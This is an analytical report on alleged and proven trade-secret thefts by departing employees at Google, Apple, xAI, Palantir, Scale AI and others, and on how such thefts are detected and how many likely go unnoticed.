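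Prosecutors allege that Samaneh sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform labeled with the defendants' first names. Copies later reached the work devices of Khosravi and of Soroor, who by then worked at a third company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. The department's announcement does not include the date the transfers began, so it is unknown how long Google took to detect them. Samaneh signed an affidavit stating that she had shared nothing confidential outside Google, which prosecutors say was false. She and Khosravi then allegedly looked up how long a phone company keeps messages. They also allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of screens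 of confidential information, a method that leaves no file transfer for an employer's software to log.

The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen. The photographs were opened on one of her devices while she was in Iran.

Prosecutors charged conspiracy, theft and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage, despite the connection with Iran. Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts six months later makes that choice look prudent. The announcement also doesn't name anyone in Iran who received the files. The three defendants first appeared in court on 19 February 2026 and are presumed innocent.

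### Valeo's source code at Nvidia

A German court convicted Mohammad Moniruzzaman, a former Valeo engineer, of infringing business secrets. He moved from Valeo to Nvidia in 2021, while the two companies were working together on a project for Mercedes-Benz. During a later video conference between the companies, Valeo employees recognised Valeo's source code on his screen and took a screenshot before he closed the window, according to Briefly's *Nvidia faces trial over engineer's stolen' code oops moment*.

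Valeo sued Nvidia in California in 2023. Outlook Business' *High-Stakes Test for AI & Auto Tech* reports that Valeo alleged Moniruzzaman had taken tens of thousands of files, and that Nvidia denied misusing them and pointed out that it had fired him.

In August 2025 the judge dismissed some of Valeo's claims against Nvidia but sent the rest to a jury because there was enough "circumstantial" evidence that Nvidia had benefited, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Trial Over Engineer’s ‘Stolen’ Code Oops Moment* (2025). Nvidia had made rapid progress on parking assistance after the engineer shared Valeo's secrets, and many functions in its code closely matched functions in the stolen code.

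xAI had nothing comparable in its suit against OpenAI. Valeo could show that its code was on the computer of a Nvidia employee, who was still working on the same kind of product. The ruling meant only that a reasonable jury could find for Valeo, however, and no jury heard the case. The companies settled in December 2025, a month before the trial, without disclosing the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

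### Apple against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, a partner whose ChatGPT it had built into its software. The other defendants are io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees. Tang Tan worked at Apple for 24 years and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu was an iPhone hardware engineer. Apple alleges that they schemed to extract information about product design, manufacturing, components, testing and suppliers to help OpenAI build consumer devices.

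On 31 August, Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that Apple also cited a laptop as proof that a former employee had opened and used its files for OpenAI. If Apple can prove that, it will have the evidence of use that xAI lacked.

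By OpenAI's count, about 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI, so Apple has accused roughly three per cent of them. At a hearing on 14 October, Apple's lawyer said that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples". That remark is hard to reconcile with a claim that the whole organisation misappropriated secrets, unless the few include managers who directed it. Tan is senior enough to have directed it, but Apple would have to prove that he did.

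At the same hearing, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the former employees from using Apple's proprietary information (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). But he called Apple's request to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask". OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026).

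In November an Apple spokesperson said that OpenAI had "already been ordered" to stop using Apple's confidential information. Such an order would be less damaging than it sounds, because a company that denies having a rival's secrets loses little by agreeing not to use them.

OpenAI and both men deny the allegations and say Apple's suit relied on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he had left. On 27 November OpenAI countersued and accused Apple of using its employment practices to "trap" staff, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Countersues Apple For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). OpenAI says Apple encourages employees to use personal Apple devices and accounts for work, then obstructs an orderly separation when they leave, which lets Apple accuse almost anyone who joins a competitor of keeping its secrets.

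This argument has some force, since people may keep old work files on their phones without meaning to. It would not excuse someone who opened and used the files at OpenAI, and Apple says its case is about deliberate theft, "not about inadvertent retention".

OpenAI also accuses Apple of theft. It says a man who worked at OpenAI for six months between two stints at Apple sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. The files included pictures of unreleased hardware, engineering data and supplier details. OpenAI says he also presented its product plans to senior Apple executives, and suggests he may have joined OpenAI to steal the files, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

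Apple said its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information, and called the accusation a distraction. OpenAI first made the accusation hours before the October hearing, which is reason for some suspicion, but a forensic search of the man's accounts could show whether they contain the files. Apple's case is due for trial on 19 July 2027.

### Sales and customer plans at Palantir and Scale AI

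Palantir and Scale AI sued mainly over sales and customer material. Palantir, a data-analytics company, sued two former engineers, Radha Jain and Joanna Cohen, in October 2025. It added Hirsh Jain, who is not related to Radha, as a defendant in December. All three had moved to Percepta, a start-up that helps businesses adopt AI. Palantir called Percepta a "copycat" and said it had entrusted Radha Jain and Cohen with its "crown jewels", including source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Says Top AI Engineers Stole Secrets for ‘Copycat’* (2025).

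In February 2026, Judge J. Paul Oetken provisionally found much more modest copying in *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Radha Jain, et al*, based on documents and testimony. According to his findings, Cohen accepted her new job on 17 February 2025. On 24 February, the day she resigned, she sent herself several documents through Slack, downloaded them to her phone and deleted them from her laptop. They included a diagram of healthcare billing, a plan for product demonstrations and a draft contract document.

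In the three days around her resignation, Cohen also viewed 62 documents in Palantir's sales library, more than in the previous four months. Some were about industries she had never worked in. She photographed some of this material with her phone. She testified that she had sent herself the documents for work, but she could not say what she needed them for, and Oetken found the explanation too vague.

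The Slack transfer set off an IT alert, but Palantir did not sue for another eight months. The defendants argued that a company facing urgent harm would have acted sooner. Oetken accepted the delay because Palantir had only a vague idea of Percepta's business until Percepta launched publicly in October 2025.

Judge Oetken barred both Jains from recruiting Palantir's employees. In one message, Hirsh Jain had said he was "down to pillage the best devs". The judge also ordered Cohen to keep to her confidentiality agreement but refused to stop the defendants from working at Percepta.

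New York, unlike California, allows reasonable noncompete agreements. Palantir's agreement covered any "similar" business, and Palantir has customers in virtually every industry, so the clause would have barred the two women from working at almost any AI company. When Oetken asked which jobs they could take at Percepta, Palantir could suggest only janitor and chief operating officer.

The injunction enforces promises in the defendants' contracts and is not a finding that they stole trade secrets. Oetken saw no evidence that Percepta or its backer, the investment firm General Catalyst, had any of Palantir's material. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Poaching Suit Called ‘Scare’ Tactic by Ex-Employees* (2026) reports that the defendants accuse Palantir of using the courts to squash their start-up. The broad non-compete supports their accusation but does not explain Cohen's copying.

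Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, sued its smaller rival Mercor in September 2025. The suit also names Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, who had joined Mercor the month before. Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 documents, including customer strategies, to a personal Google Drive while he was in touch with Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). Scale also alleges that he met Mercor's chief executive while still working at Scale. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's claim that he shared the documents with Mercor.

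According to TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, Mercor replied that Ling had told it about "old documents" in his Drive. Mercor said it had never opened them and had offered to have him destroy them. It accepts that Ling had files but denies receiving them. Scale had good reason to be wary of the offer, because destroying the files might also destroy evidence of who had opened them. The defendants in Palantir's case agreed to a safer arrangement, in which they had their devices copied for investigators before returning Palantir's material.

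### Who takes secrets, and when

Most of the accused are engineers, though Ling and Cohen worked closely with customers. Wang and Zhang were leaving for companies with Chinese owners. In three of the civil suits, the hiring company was new to the plaintiff's market. Mercor and Percepta are young companies, and OpenAI had not yet released a consumer device when Apple sued it.

A newcomer has the most to learn from an established company's files, but also the most need to hire that company's experienced staff. The established company has a strong motive to slow the newcomer down with a lawsuit, so one would expect these suits whether or not theft is common.

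The alleged copying usually happened close to the employee's departure, after a new employer had made an offer or begun talks.

| Case | Material | When the accused took it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Ding | AI chips and data-centre systems | From 19 months before he resigned | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage; both sides appealing (October 2026) |
| United States v. Wang | Self-driving code and designs | Mostly within days of his last day | Charged; left the country (May 2023) |
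| Ghandali sisters and Khosravi | Phone-processor designs | While employed, with photographs of screens afterwards | Charged (February 2026) |
| Valeo v. Nvidia | Driver-assistance code | Before the engineer moved in 2021 | Settled (December 2025) |
| xAI v. Li | AI source code | Three days before he resigned | In progress (June 2026) |
| xAI v. OpenAI | AI source code and methods, data-centre plans | Mostly around departures | Dismissed with prejudice (June 2026); xAI appealing |
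| Palantir v. Jain | Sales and customer documents | On the day Cohen resigned | Partial injunction (February 2026) |
| Scale AI v. Mercor | Customer strategies | During talks with Mercor | Suit filed (September 2025) |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Device designs, manufacturing, suppliers | Around moves to OpenAI | Trial set for July 2027 |
| OpenAI's counterclaim | Device designs and plans | During six months at OpenAI | Filed (November 2026) |

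This pattern may partly come from where companies look. Apple checked its logs in the month after Wang left, and employers have much less reason to examine the accounts of someone who shows no sign of leaving. Ding's first uploads suggest that early copying happens and can go unnoticed.

All three prosecutions concern technical secrets, while the disputes over sales and customer documents are all civil. This fits the Justice Department's stated interest in protecting critical technology from hostile states. A rival's customer strategy can be valuable, but it is unlikely to affect national security.

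### How the cases ended

Of the three American prosecutions in the table, only Ding's has reached a verdict. Of the six civil suits, not counting OpenAI's counterclaim, one ended in a settlement and one in a dismissal that xAI is appealing. The other four had no final result when last reported. No jury in any of the six has decided whether a new employer used stolen secrets. Six suits are too few to estimate how often such suits succeed, and several are little more than a year old.

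In May 2026 a Delaware jury ordered the engine manufacturer Cummins to pay the software company C3.ai $23.3 million for stealing secrets it had learned during a three-year partnership, according to *Cummins Owes C3.ai $23 Million for Fuel Tool Trade Secret Theft* (2026). The jury found that Cummins had stolen five of the six alleged secrets, and it valued one of them, a set of trial code modules, at $15.3 million. A company suing a former partner usually knows what it shared and with whom, which gives it an advantage over one suing a rival that hired its employee.

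Companies suing over departing employees have more often won early restrictions on the disputed files. xAI obtained an order against Xuechen Li within five days of suing, and Palantir obtained one against Radha Jain and Cohen within four. OpenAI made its promise to Apple after about three months. In all three disputes, the defendants agreed to the restrictions or conceded that the judge would impose them, so the restrictions are not evidence of theft.

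## How do these thefts come to light?

Most of these thefts were discovered after the files had been taken, when an employer checked a departing employee's records or someone recognised the employer's material in another person's or company's possession. Automatic alerts exposed a few transfers, but there is no public account of an alert stopping the copying that led to charges or a lawsuit. None of the cases began with a confession. OpenAI already knew about its 2023 breach when the press made it public.

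### What alerted the owners

The facts about Samaneh Ghandali, Weibao Wang and Xuechen Li in this table are still allegations.

| Case | What alerted the owner | Detection lag | Did the owner stop the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, main uploads (Google) | A tip about his investor presentation | 587 days | No |
| Linwei Ding, December 2023 upload (Google) | Monitoring of transfers | Up to 6 days | No |
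| Samaneh Ghandali (Google) | Security systems | Unknown | No, but Google later cut off her access |
| Weibao Wang (Apple) | Log review after he left | A few weeks, or about 21 months if he took source code in 2016 | No |
| Xuechen Li (xAI) | Routine log review after he left | 17 days | No |
| Joanna Cohen (Palantir) | Automatic alert | Probably short, since the transfer itself set off the alert | No |
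| Mohammad Moniruzzaman (Valeo) | Valeo employees saw its code on his screen | Found after he had changed jobs | No |
| Intruder at OpenAI, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Intruders at OpenAI, May 2026 | Activity in its code repositories | Days | Partly: they took credentials but, according to OpenAI, no code |

The gap between Google's 587 days and xAI's 17 may reflect when the copying began rather than better monitoring at xAI. Ding began 19 months before he resigned, while Li allegedly copied files a week before his last day. When Ding uploaded more files in December 2023, Google reacted within six days, faster than xAI did.

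Detecting a theft quickly is useful even after the files have been taken, because the owner may still be able to prevent their use. xAI discovered the alleged theft eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. Google was too late to do this with Ding's main uploads, because he had already been pitching to investors for a year when it found them.

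Two of the thefts were discovered without security software, after Ding presented his company on a stage in Beijing and Moniruzzaman showed Valeo's code to Valeo's own staff. InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* describes a similar case, in which a large technology organisation learned of a theft when it saw a former employee at a trade show selling a product very similar to its own. Such discoveries depend on the thief showing the material, or something made from it, to someone who recognises it. Outsiders would see little to recognise if a company used a stolen training method inside its own data centre.

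Asking employees was an unreliable way to uncover theft. Ding signed a false affidavit, and Ghandali and Li allegedly signed false statements. The admission xAI attributes to Li came three days after the company had found the upload in its logs.

Li's signed certificate was still useful to xAI in court. The first of the four claims in its complaint is that he breached the certificate and his confidentiality agreement. The others are misappropriation, violation of California's computer-access law, and fraud. Such certificates are worth collecting because a contract claim may succeed even if the files contain no trade secrets, but they don't show that nothing is missing.

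### Logs that nobody read

Google's systems logged Ding's main uploads as they happened, but nobody searched his history until the tip arrived.

In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) assume that a company can easily log everyone's actions but cannot closely examine everyone's logs all the time. Automated tools can narrow the search, but a person usually has to decide whether a transfer looks suspicious. The study, from the CERT security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore proposes a closer review when someone is about to leave.

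Ding's resignation was an obvious reason for such a review, but the tip arrived only two nights later, so it is impossible to know whether Google would have searched his full history without the tip.

A review of this kind worked in Wang's case, but it came late. The Department of Justice dates three of the six alleged thefts to 14 and 15 April 2018, the weekend before his last day, and another to about 18 April, two days after it. Apple looked at the logs in May. A review during his notice period might have caught some of the copying.

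### How far back should an employer look?

The CERT study estimates that about 70 per cent of insiders who steal intellectual property can be caught by reviewing their last 60 days at work. This figure comes from 26 cases and a statistical model, so people giving security advice could easily misuse it.

CERT's database held 93 cases of intellectual-property theft at the time, all of which had reached a US court and had enough public information for the researchers to understand them. They kept the 26 cases in which the insider stole before leaving, the employer discovered the theft afterwards, and exact dates were available. They excluded 45 because the events happened in a different order or the file did not record the order, and 22 more because exact dates were missing.

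For each case, Moore and colleagues counted the days between the last known theft and the insider's departure. They then fitted a geometric distribution to the results. Counting back from the last day at work, this model gives each day the same probability *p* of being the day of the last theft, provided that no theft happened on a later day. The share of last thefts within the final *n* days is then

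1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The best fit was *p* = 0.02049, which gives about 71 per cent for 60 days. The researchers also generated 1,000 data sets from the model and got almost exactly 70 per cent. With only three weeks of review, the figure falls to about a third. Beyond about 130 days, each extra day of review adds very little.

The model fit the real cases poorly, and a standard test found that the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017). The 1,000 simulated data sets were still based on only 26 real cases. The researchers acknowledged both the small sample and the poor fit. They considered their estimate cautious because the model led to a longer review than the raw data did.

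A bigger limitation is that the 70 per cent is the share of cases in which the evidence would have been somewhere in the logs a reviewer was reading, whether or not the reviewer would have recognised it. The study left for later research how to tell theft from ordinary work, and the researchers knew of no organisation that had tried their method.

The recent AI cases fit the 60-day rule, but Ding's shows what it can miss:

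| Employee | Last known taking before the last day at work | Would a 60-day review include it? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 7 days | Yes | Nothing known |
| Cohen | On the day she resigned | Yes | Nothing known |
| Wang | 1 day, with another alleged theft 2 days after he left | Yes | Any copying in August 2016 |
| Ding | 34 days | Yes, the 66 files of December 2023 | All of the main uploads, which ended 248 days before |

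By the study's measure, a 60-day review would have caught Ding, because his last upload from Google's network fell within that period. But Google had already found that upload, and the trade secrets were in earlier ones. A short review is a reasonable way to decide whom to investigate, but once it turns up something suspicious, the employer should search that person's whole history.

The study also assumes that most of the harm comes after the insider leaves. That assumption fits an engineer who takes files to a new job, but Ding was raising money for other companies while Google still employed him. He would not have qualified for the sample, because Google discovered his main theft a week before his last day.

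CERT also examined a larger set of 48 cases, in which more than half of the insiders stole at least some of the information within 30 days of leaving. This supports checking departing employees first, although it doesn't cover people who steal and stay in their jobs.

### Who ends up in court

Statistics from civil suits also suggest that the thief is usually someone the owner knows. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Snyder, Sapoznikow and colleagues, 2010) found that the accused was an employee or business partner in more than 85 per cent of cases.

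The researchers, all lawyers at the firm O'Melveny & Myers, studied 394 written decisions by federal trial courts from 1950 to 2008. They searched for opinions that used the phrase "trade secret" at least three times. They drew a random quarter of the 4,162 results up to 2007 and kept the 273 cases in which the court had decided a substantive trade-secret issue. They then added all 121 such cases from 2008, which made up almost a third of the sample.

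The 85 per cent figure leaves 15 per cent for outsiders, but their true share of thefts may be higher. A company can sue a former engineer whose name is in its logs, but it often can't identify a hacker, let alone bring one to an American court. OpenAI's 2023 intruder, for example, would not appear in a study like this. Snyder and colleagues note more broadly that many misappropriations never become disputes, many disputes never reach court, and many lawsuits never produce a written decision.

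They also found that owners were twice as likely to win an early court order against an employee as against a business partner. This may be because employers control the employee's laptop and accounts, and so have better evidence.

Owners filed more than 1,500 trade-secret suits in federal district courts in 2025, a record, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking trends in trade secret litigation* (2026). The increase could mean more theft, better detection or a greater willingness to sue. LexisNexis points to more frequent job changes and the lasting effect of the 2016 law that gave owners a federal claim. Neither is evidence that employees have become more likely to steal.

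### Most insider alerts have an innocent explanation

A security team has to distinguish thieves from the much larger number of employees who break rules carelessly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives some idea of the proportions. It draws on anonymised incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, contributed by almost a hundred organisations, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. More than 22,000 of these incidents were confirmed breaches, in which someone unauthorised obtained data.

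Insiders deliberately misused their access in 766 of the breaches, just under 4 per cent. The motive was convenience in 60 per cent of these, as when someone emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33 per cent and espionage in 4 per cent.

These figures make Google's mistake in December 2023 easier to understand. Ding and Cohen both gave work-related reasons for their copying. Investigators must hear such explanations often, and many will be true. An alert can show that a file moved, but finding out why takes further checks, such as a search for earlier transfers.

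Accidental leaks also trigger alerts, which makes theft harder to spot. Data-loss software watches for company information going to unapproved places, and Verizon examined about 4.3 million events from such software that involved insiders with no malicious intent. Employees' use of unapproved AI services had become the third most common type. They sent source code to outside AI models more often than any other material, so an alert about source code at an AI company may well come from an engineer asking a chatbot for help.

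Verizon's sample is large but not representative, because it contains only what a changing set of contributors found and chose to share. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts insider misuse at 8 per cent of breaches in the 2024 edition, 7 per cent in 2025 and 3 per cent in 2026. The full report attributes some of the fall to changes in who contributes and how well they can detect malicious insiders, so the figures don't show that insider theft has halved.

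The report recommends a simple review of recent activity when someone with access to the most sensitive data resigns or loses their job. It says this has caught "numerous breaches" in its data, but doesn't say how many.

Research on workplace fraud better shows how much tips matter. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and 43 per cent of cases came to light after a tip. More than half of the tips came from employees.

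Ding's 19 months look less unusual next to that figure. Theft of secrets probably takes longer to notice than fraud, because a copied file stays where it was, while fraud usually takes money that someone may eventually miss. Ding's colleagues also had less to report. The intern who scanned his badge knew he was away, but Ding had not told her about his company.

The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, each of which had suffered at least one serious insider incident. Careless or mistaken employees caused about two thirds of the total. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports that incidents in the study took an average of 67 days to contain, which is different from the time taken to discover them. DTEX, an insider-risk company, sponsored the Ponemon study.

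IBM puts the average time to identify and contain a breach of any kind, including attacks by outsiders, at 247 days, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Neither average is a good benchmark for the 17 days at xAI or the 587 days at Google, because those counts end at discovery, not containment.

### What companies say their controls cover

The indictments contain the most detailed public descriptions of Google's and Apple's controls against insiders. Because prosecutors had to show that the companies took reasonable measures to protect their secrets, they had good reason to list every precaution but little reason to examine how well it worked.

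Apple restricted knowledge of its self-driving project to about 5,000 of its more than 135,000 full-time employees, and even fewer could open the confidential databases. Everyone on the project had to attend secrecy training. Apple also prohibited employees from keeping its intellectual property on devices they did not personally control.

According to the Department of Justice, Google monitored its network, identified every device that joined it, posted guards, put cameras at most building entrances and required employees to escort their guests.

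Most of these measures keep people out or make the rules clear, so they are much weaker against an employee whose job already gives him access. Apple gave Wang broad access to the databases because he worked on software for labelling objects on the road. According to InformIT, insiders usually take information they already use at work, during normal working hours. Limiting access reduces the number of possible thieves and the amount each can take, but catching one still depends on monitoring and on someone following up on what it finds.

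The safety frameworks that California requires of large AI developers do little to bring these thefts to light, because they only have to cover the theft of unreleased model weights, not of chip designs like the ones Ding took.

Reviews at resignation are also little help against an employee who stays and passes information to a foreign state. The CERT study excluded national-security espionage and deferred research on insiders who stay to later work. Verizon warns that outsiders could blackmail some employees into cooperating. It cites a security company's data from almost 270,000 work computers, on which about one employee in 500 had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. These employees might be vulnerable to blackmail, though the data do not show that any were coerced. An employee who was blackmailed and stayed would have no leaving date to prompt a search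 of the logs.

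## How many thefts are never discovered or never made public?

Nobody knows how many thefts stay hidden. Estimating the total from public cases would require knowing what share of thefts owners discover and what share of those become public. Surveys suggest that many employees take some company data when they leave. Few of those incidents reach a court, but no source measures how often someone takes valuable AI secrets.

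### The arithmetic

Suppose that N thefts occur, that owners detect a share *d* of them, and that a share *r* of the detected thefts becomes public. The number of visible thefts, K, is then

K = N × *d* × *r*

The estimated total, N, is K / (*d* × *r*). With ten visible thefts and both rates at one half, N is 10 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 40. If owners detect one theft in ten and one in five of those becomes public, N is 10 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 500, and the ten visible cases are equally consistent with both estimates.

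| Total thefts if ten are visible | Half become public | One in five becomes public | One in ten becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners detect half | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Owners detect a quarter | 80 | 200 | 400 |
| Owners detect one in ten | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |

Court papers and news reports give K but not *d* or *r*. Outsiders can't tell a theft the owner kept quiet about from one the owner never noticed.

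The number of known thefts, K, is itself uncertain. There are about ten well-known court disputes over former employees, but xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI rest partly on the same alleged copying. Courts have convicted someone in only two of the ten, Linwei Ding in California and Valeo's former engineer in Germany. If those were the only real thefts, the two worked examples would give totals of 8 and 100 instead of 40 and 500.

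The visible cases may also be a poor guide to which kind of theft is most common. Suppose departing employees committed nine of ten visible thefts and a foreign state's hackers committed one. Suppose also that half of employee thefts are discovered and half of those are made public, while both rates are one tenth for the hackers, who hide their tracks and whom the victim can't sue. The totals would then be 36 thefts by employees and 100 by hackers, so hackers would account for a tenth of the visible thefts but almost three quarters of all thefts. These rates are invented, but hackers are probably harder to detect than employees whose names are in the logs.

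The formula is not useful when K is zero, because it then gives N = 0 whatever the rates are. This is a problem for thefts of a leading model's unreleased weights, since none of the main cases is a confirmed example. A more useful calculation is the probability that N thefts would all stay hidden. If each theft has the same independent chance of becoming visible, that probability is (1 − *d* × *r*)ᴺ. For ten thefts, it is about 6 per cent with both rates at one half, but 82 per cent with rates of one tenth and one fifth. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence that few such thefts have happened only if one already believes that they usually become public.

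### Thefts that nobody has found yet

Some of the hidden thefts will come to light later. Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's main uploads. If detection lags followed an exponential distribution with that mean, the share of thefts discovered within *t* months of their start would be

1 − e^(−*t*/19)

By this formula, owners would have found 47 per cent of the thefts that began a year ago and 72 per cent of those that began two years ago. The 19-month delay comes from a single case, so these percentages only illustrate the effect. xAI says it found Li's upload after 17 days, and if that delay were typical, owners would already have found nearly every theft that began a year ago.

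Delays in discovery can also create a false trend. If thefts had begun at a steady rate since January 2023, by December 2026 owners would have found about 88 per cent of those from 2023 but only about 26 per cent of those from the past 12 months. The known cases, sorted by the date the copying began, would show a steep decline even though the rate of theft had not changed.

An exponential distribution also assumes that an undiscovered theft has the same chance of being discovered each month, however long ago it happened. This is probably wrong, because employers look hardest at someone's records around the time that person leaves, and a theft they miss then may never be discovered. The model also assumes that owners eventually discover every theft, which is almost certainly too optimistic.

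Some lags are far longer than 19 months. A public list of Chinese espionage against the United States, kept by the think tank CSIS, includes the Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung. The Justice Department charged him in 2008, and prosecutors determined that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. A lag of 29 years would be practically impossible in an exponential model with a mean of 19 months. Averages taken from known cases are also too short, because they leave out thefts that are still hidden.

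Months or years can pass between a company's discovery of a theft or breach and its public disclosure. Prosecutors made Ding's case public about ten weeks after Google discovered the main theft. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 breach about 15 months after the company told its staff. Apple reviewed Weibao Wang's access logs in May 2018, but the charges against him were not made public until May 2023.

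### What departing employees admit

Surveys of employees don't depend on employers noticing a theft, because they ask people what they took. eWeek's *Half of Ex-Employees Walk Off with Corporate Data* reports a survey of 3,317 people in six countries by the Ponemon Institute for the security company Symantec. Half of those who had left or lost a job in the previous year had kept confidential company data, and about 40 per cent planned to use it in their new jobs. In an earlier Ponemon survey of 945 people who left or lost a job in 2008, more than 59 per cent had kept company data, eWeek reported. In a later survey, the share was 40 per cent, according to BetaNews' *40 percent of employees take data with them when leaving a job*.

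These figures cover much more than trade secrets. In the survey of people who left jobs in 2008, 65 per cent of those who took something took email lists, 45 per cent took non-financial business information and 39 per cent took customer information such as contact lists. A salesperson who keeps a contact list counts the same as an engineer who copies a chip design. Symantec, which sponsored both Ponemon surveys, sold software to prevent data loss and stood to benefit from high figures. But respondents had reason to hide what they had done, which would make the figures too low.

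For *The state of human risk in 2026*, Mimecast, which also sells security products, asked 1,000 American adults more narrowly whether they had intentionally shared confidential information outside their organisation, and 15 per cent said they had. Twenty-one per cent said someone outside had asked them for non-public company information. Nine per cent named a competitor as the source of such a request, 7 per cent a recruiter and 5 per cent someone claiming to represent a government. Mimecast also asked which data would be valuable to someone leaving a job. Just over a quarter rated AI models or training data "very valuable", fewer than chose customer and supplier contacts, though this does not show how many had taken such data.

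Apple's dispute with OpenAI allows a rough comparison between what employees admit in surveys and what owners allege. By OpenAI's count, about 400 people have left Apple for OpenAI, and Apple has accused at least 13 of them. If the 400 behaved like the leavers in the surveys, about 160 to 240 of them kept something, and Apple has accused between 5 and 8 per cent of those who took data. How many thefts Apple has missed depends heavily on the definition of theft, because most of the others may have kept things that no sensible company would sue over. Apple also hasn't yet proved its claims against the 13.

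In the BetaNews report, 71 per cent of British and American IT leaders said they could see incidents of data exfiltration, while 24 per cent said they could not. These figures measure visibility rather than detection. Google could see Ding's uploads in its logs but missed them for 19 months, so companies with this visibility will detect only some of their thefts.

The nearest evidence on how many discovered thefts become public comes from the six-country survey, in which 47 per cent of respondents said their organisation takes action when people leave with sensitive information against company policy. That action may be only a warning letter, so the share of discovered thefts that reach a court or a newspaper is probably much lower than 47 per cent. In the same survey, 68 per cent said their organisation took no steps to stop employees from using other companies' confidential information.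 Such an organisation is unlikely to notice when a recruit brings stolen files, let alone report it.

None of these surveys focused specifically on AI researchers. Large AI companies probably have better monitoring than the average employer, but their engineers also have more valuable files and more offers from competitors. The surveys therefore make it likely that much minor copying at AI companies goes unreported, but they don't show how often someone takes a whole code base.

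### Counting lawsuits

Charles River Associates' *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) counted 1,552 new federal trade-secret suits in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024. The consultancy's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025) found that 36 suits filed in the first half of 2025 mentioned artificial intelligence, compared with 20 a year before. The consultancy later reported a 92 per cent rise in such suits from the first half of 2025. If that compares the two halves of the year, there were about 69 in the second half and 105 in the whole year, or about 7 per cent of all federal trade-secret suits.

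Few of these suits concern theft from a large AI developer. High-profile examples from early 2025 involved robots and medical AI source code. Companies in every industry now describe their products as using AI, so keyword searches will find more suits each year even if AI companies lose no more secrets than before.

The official count of trade-secret suits is much lower than LexisNexis's. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Intellectual Property Rights Cases Filed* lists 774 private cases under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and four involving the government, in the year to 30 September 2025. According to LexisNexis, more than 80 per cent of the roughly 1,500 federal trade-secret suits in 2025 included a claim under that act, or over 1,200. The periods differ by three months, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. More likely, the courts file each case under one main heading, so a suit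 that is mainly about a broken contract is left out of the official figure even if it also alleges stolen secrets.

Two careful counts of public documents can differ by more than a third, so estimates of secret thefts need much wider margins of error. The number of suits also doesn't equal the number of thefts. Li's alleged copying appears in two suits, while Apple's single suit covers at least 13 people.

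These totals miss state court suits and disputes that companies settle before filing, and they include claims that fail. Even a perfect count of lawsuits would be little help in estimating the share of discovered thefts that become public, because the number that owners handled privately is unknown.

### Government caseloads

The most quoted government figures come from Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI. In January 2022 he said more than 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal American information and technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). He added that the FBI opened a new case to counter Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours, or roughly 730 a year.

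Wray's figures could overstate the number of thefts, because an investigation begins with a suspicion and may find nothing. They could also understate it, because the FBI cannot investigate thefts that neither it nor the victim has noticed. His second figure covers intelligence operations in general, which need not involve technology. Both figures extend beyond AI companies, and both exclude cases in which an engineer takes files to an American rival.

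On 30 September 2014 the FBI had 102 open investigations into theft of trade secrets, out of 357 intellectual-property cases, according to the Department of Justice. Wray's 2022 figure is about twenty times larger, but the difference doesn't measure growth in theft, because his figure includes many kinds of activity and is limited to one country, while the 2014 figure counts only trade-secret theft, regardless of who was responsible.

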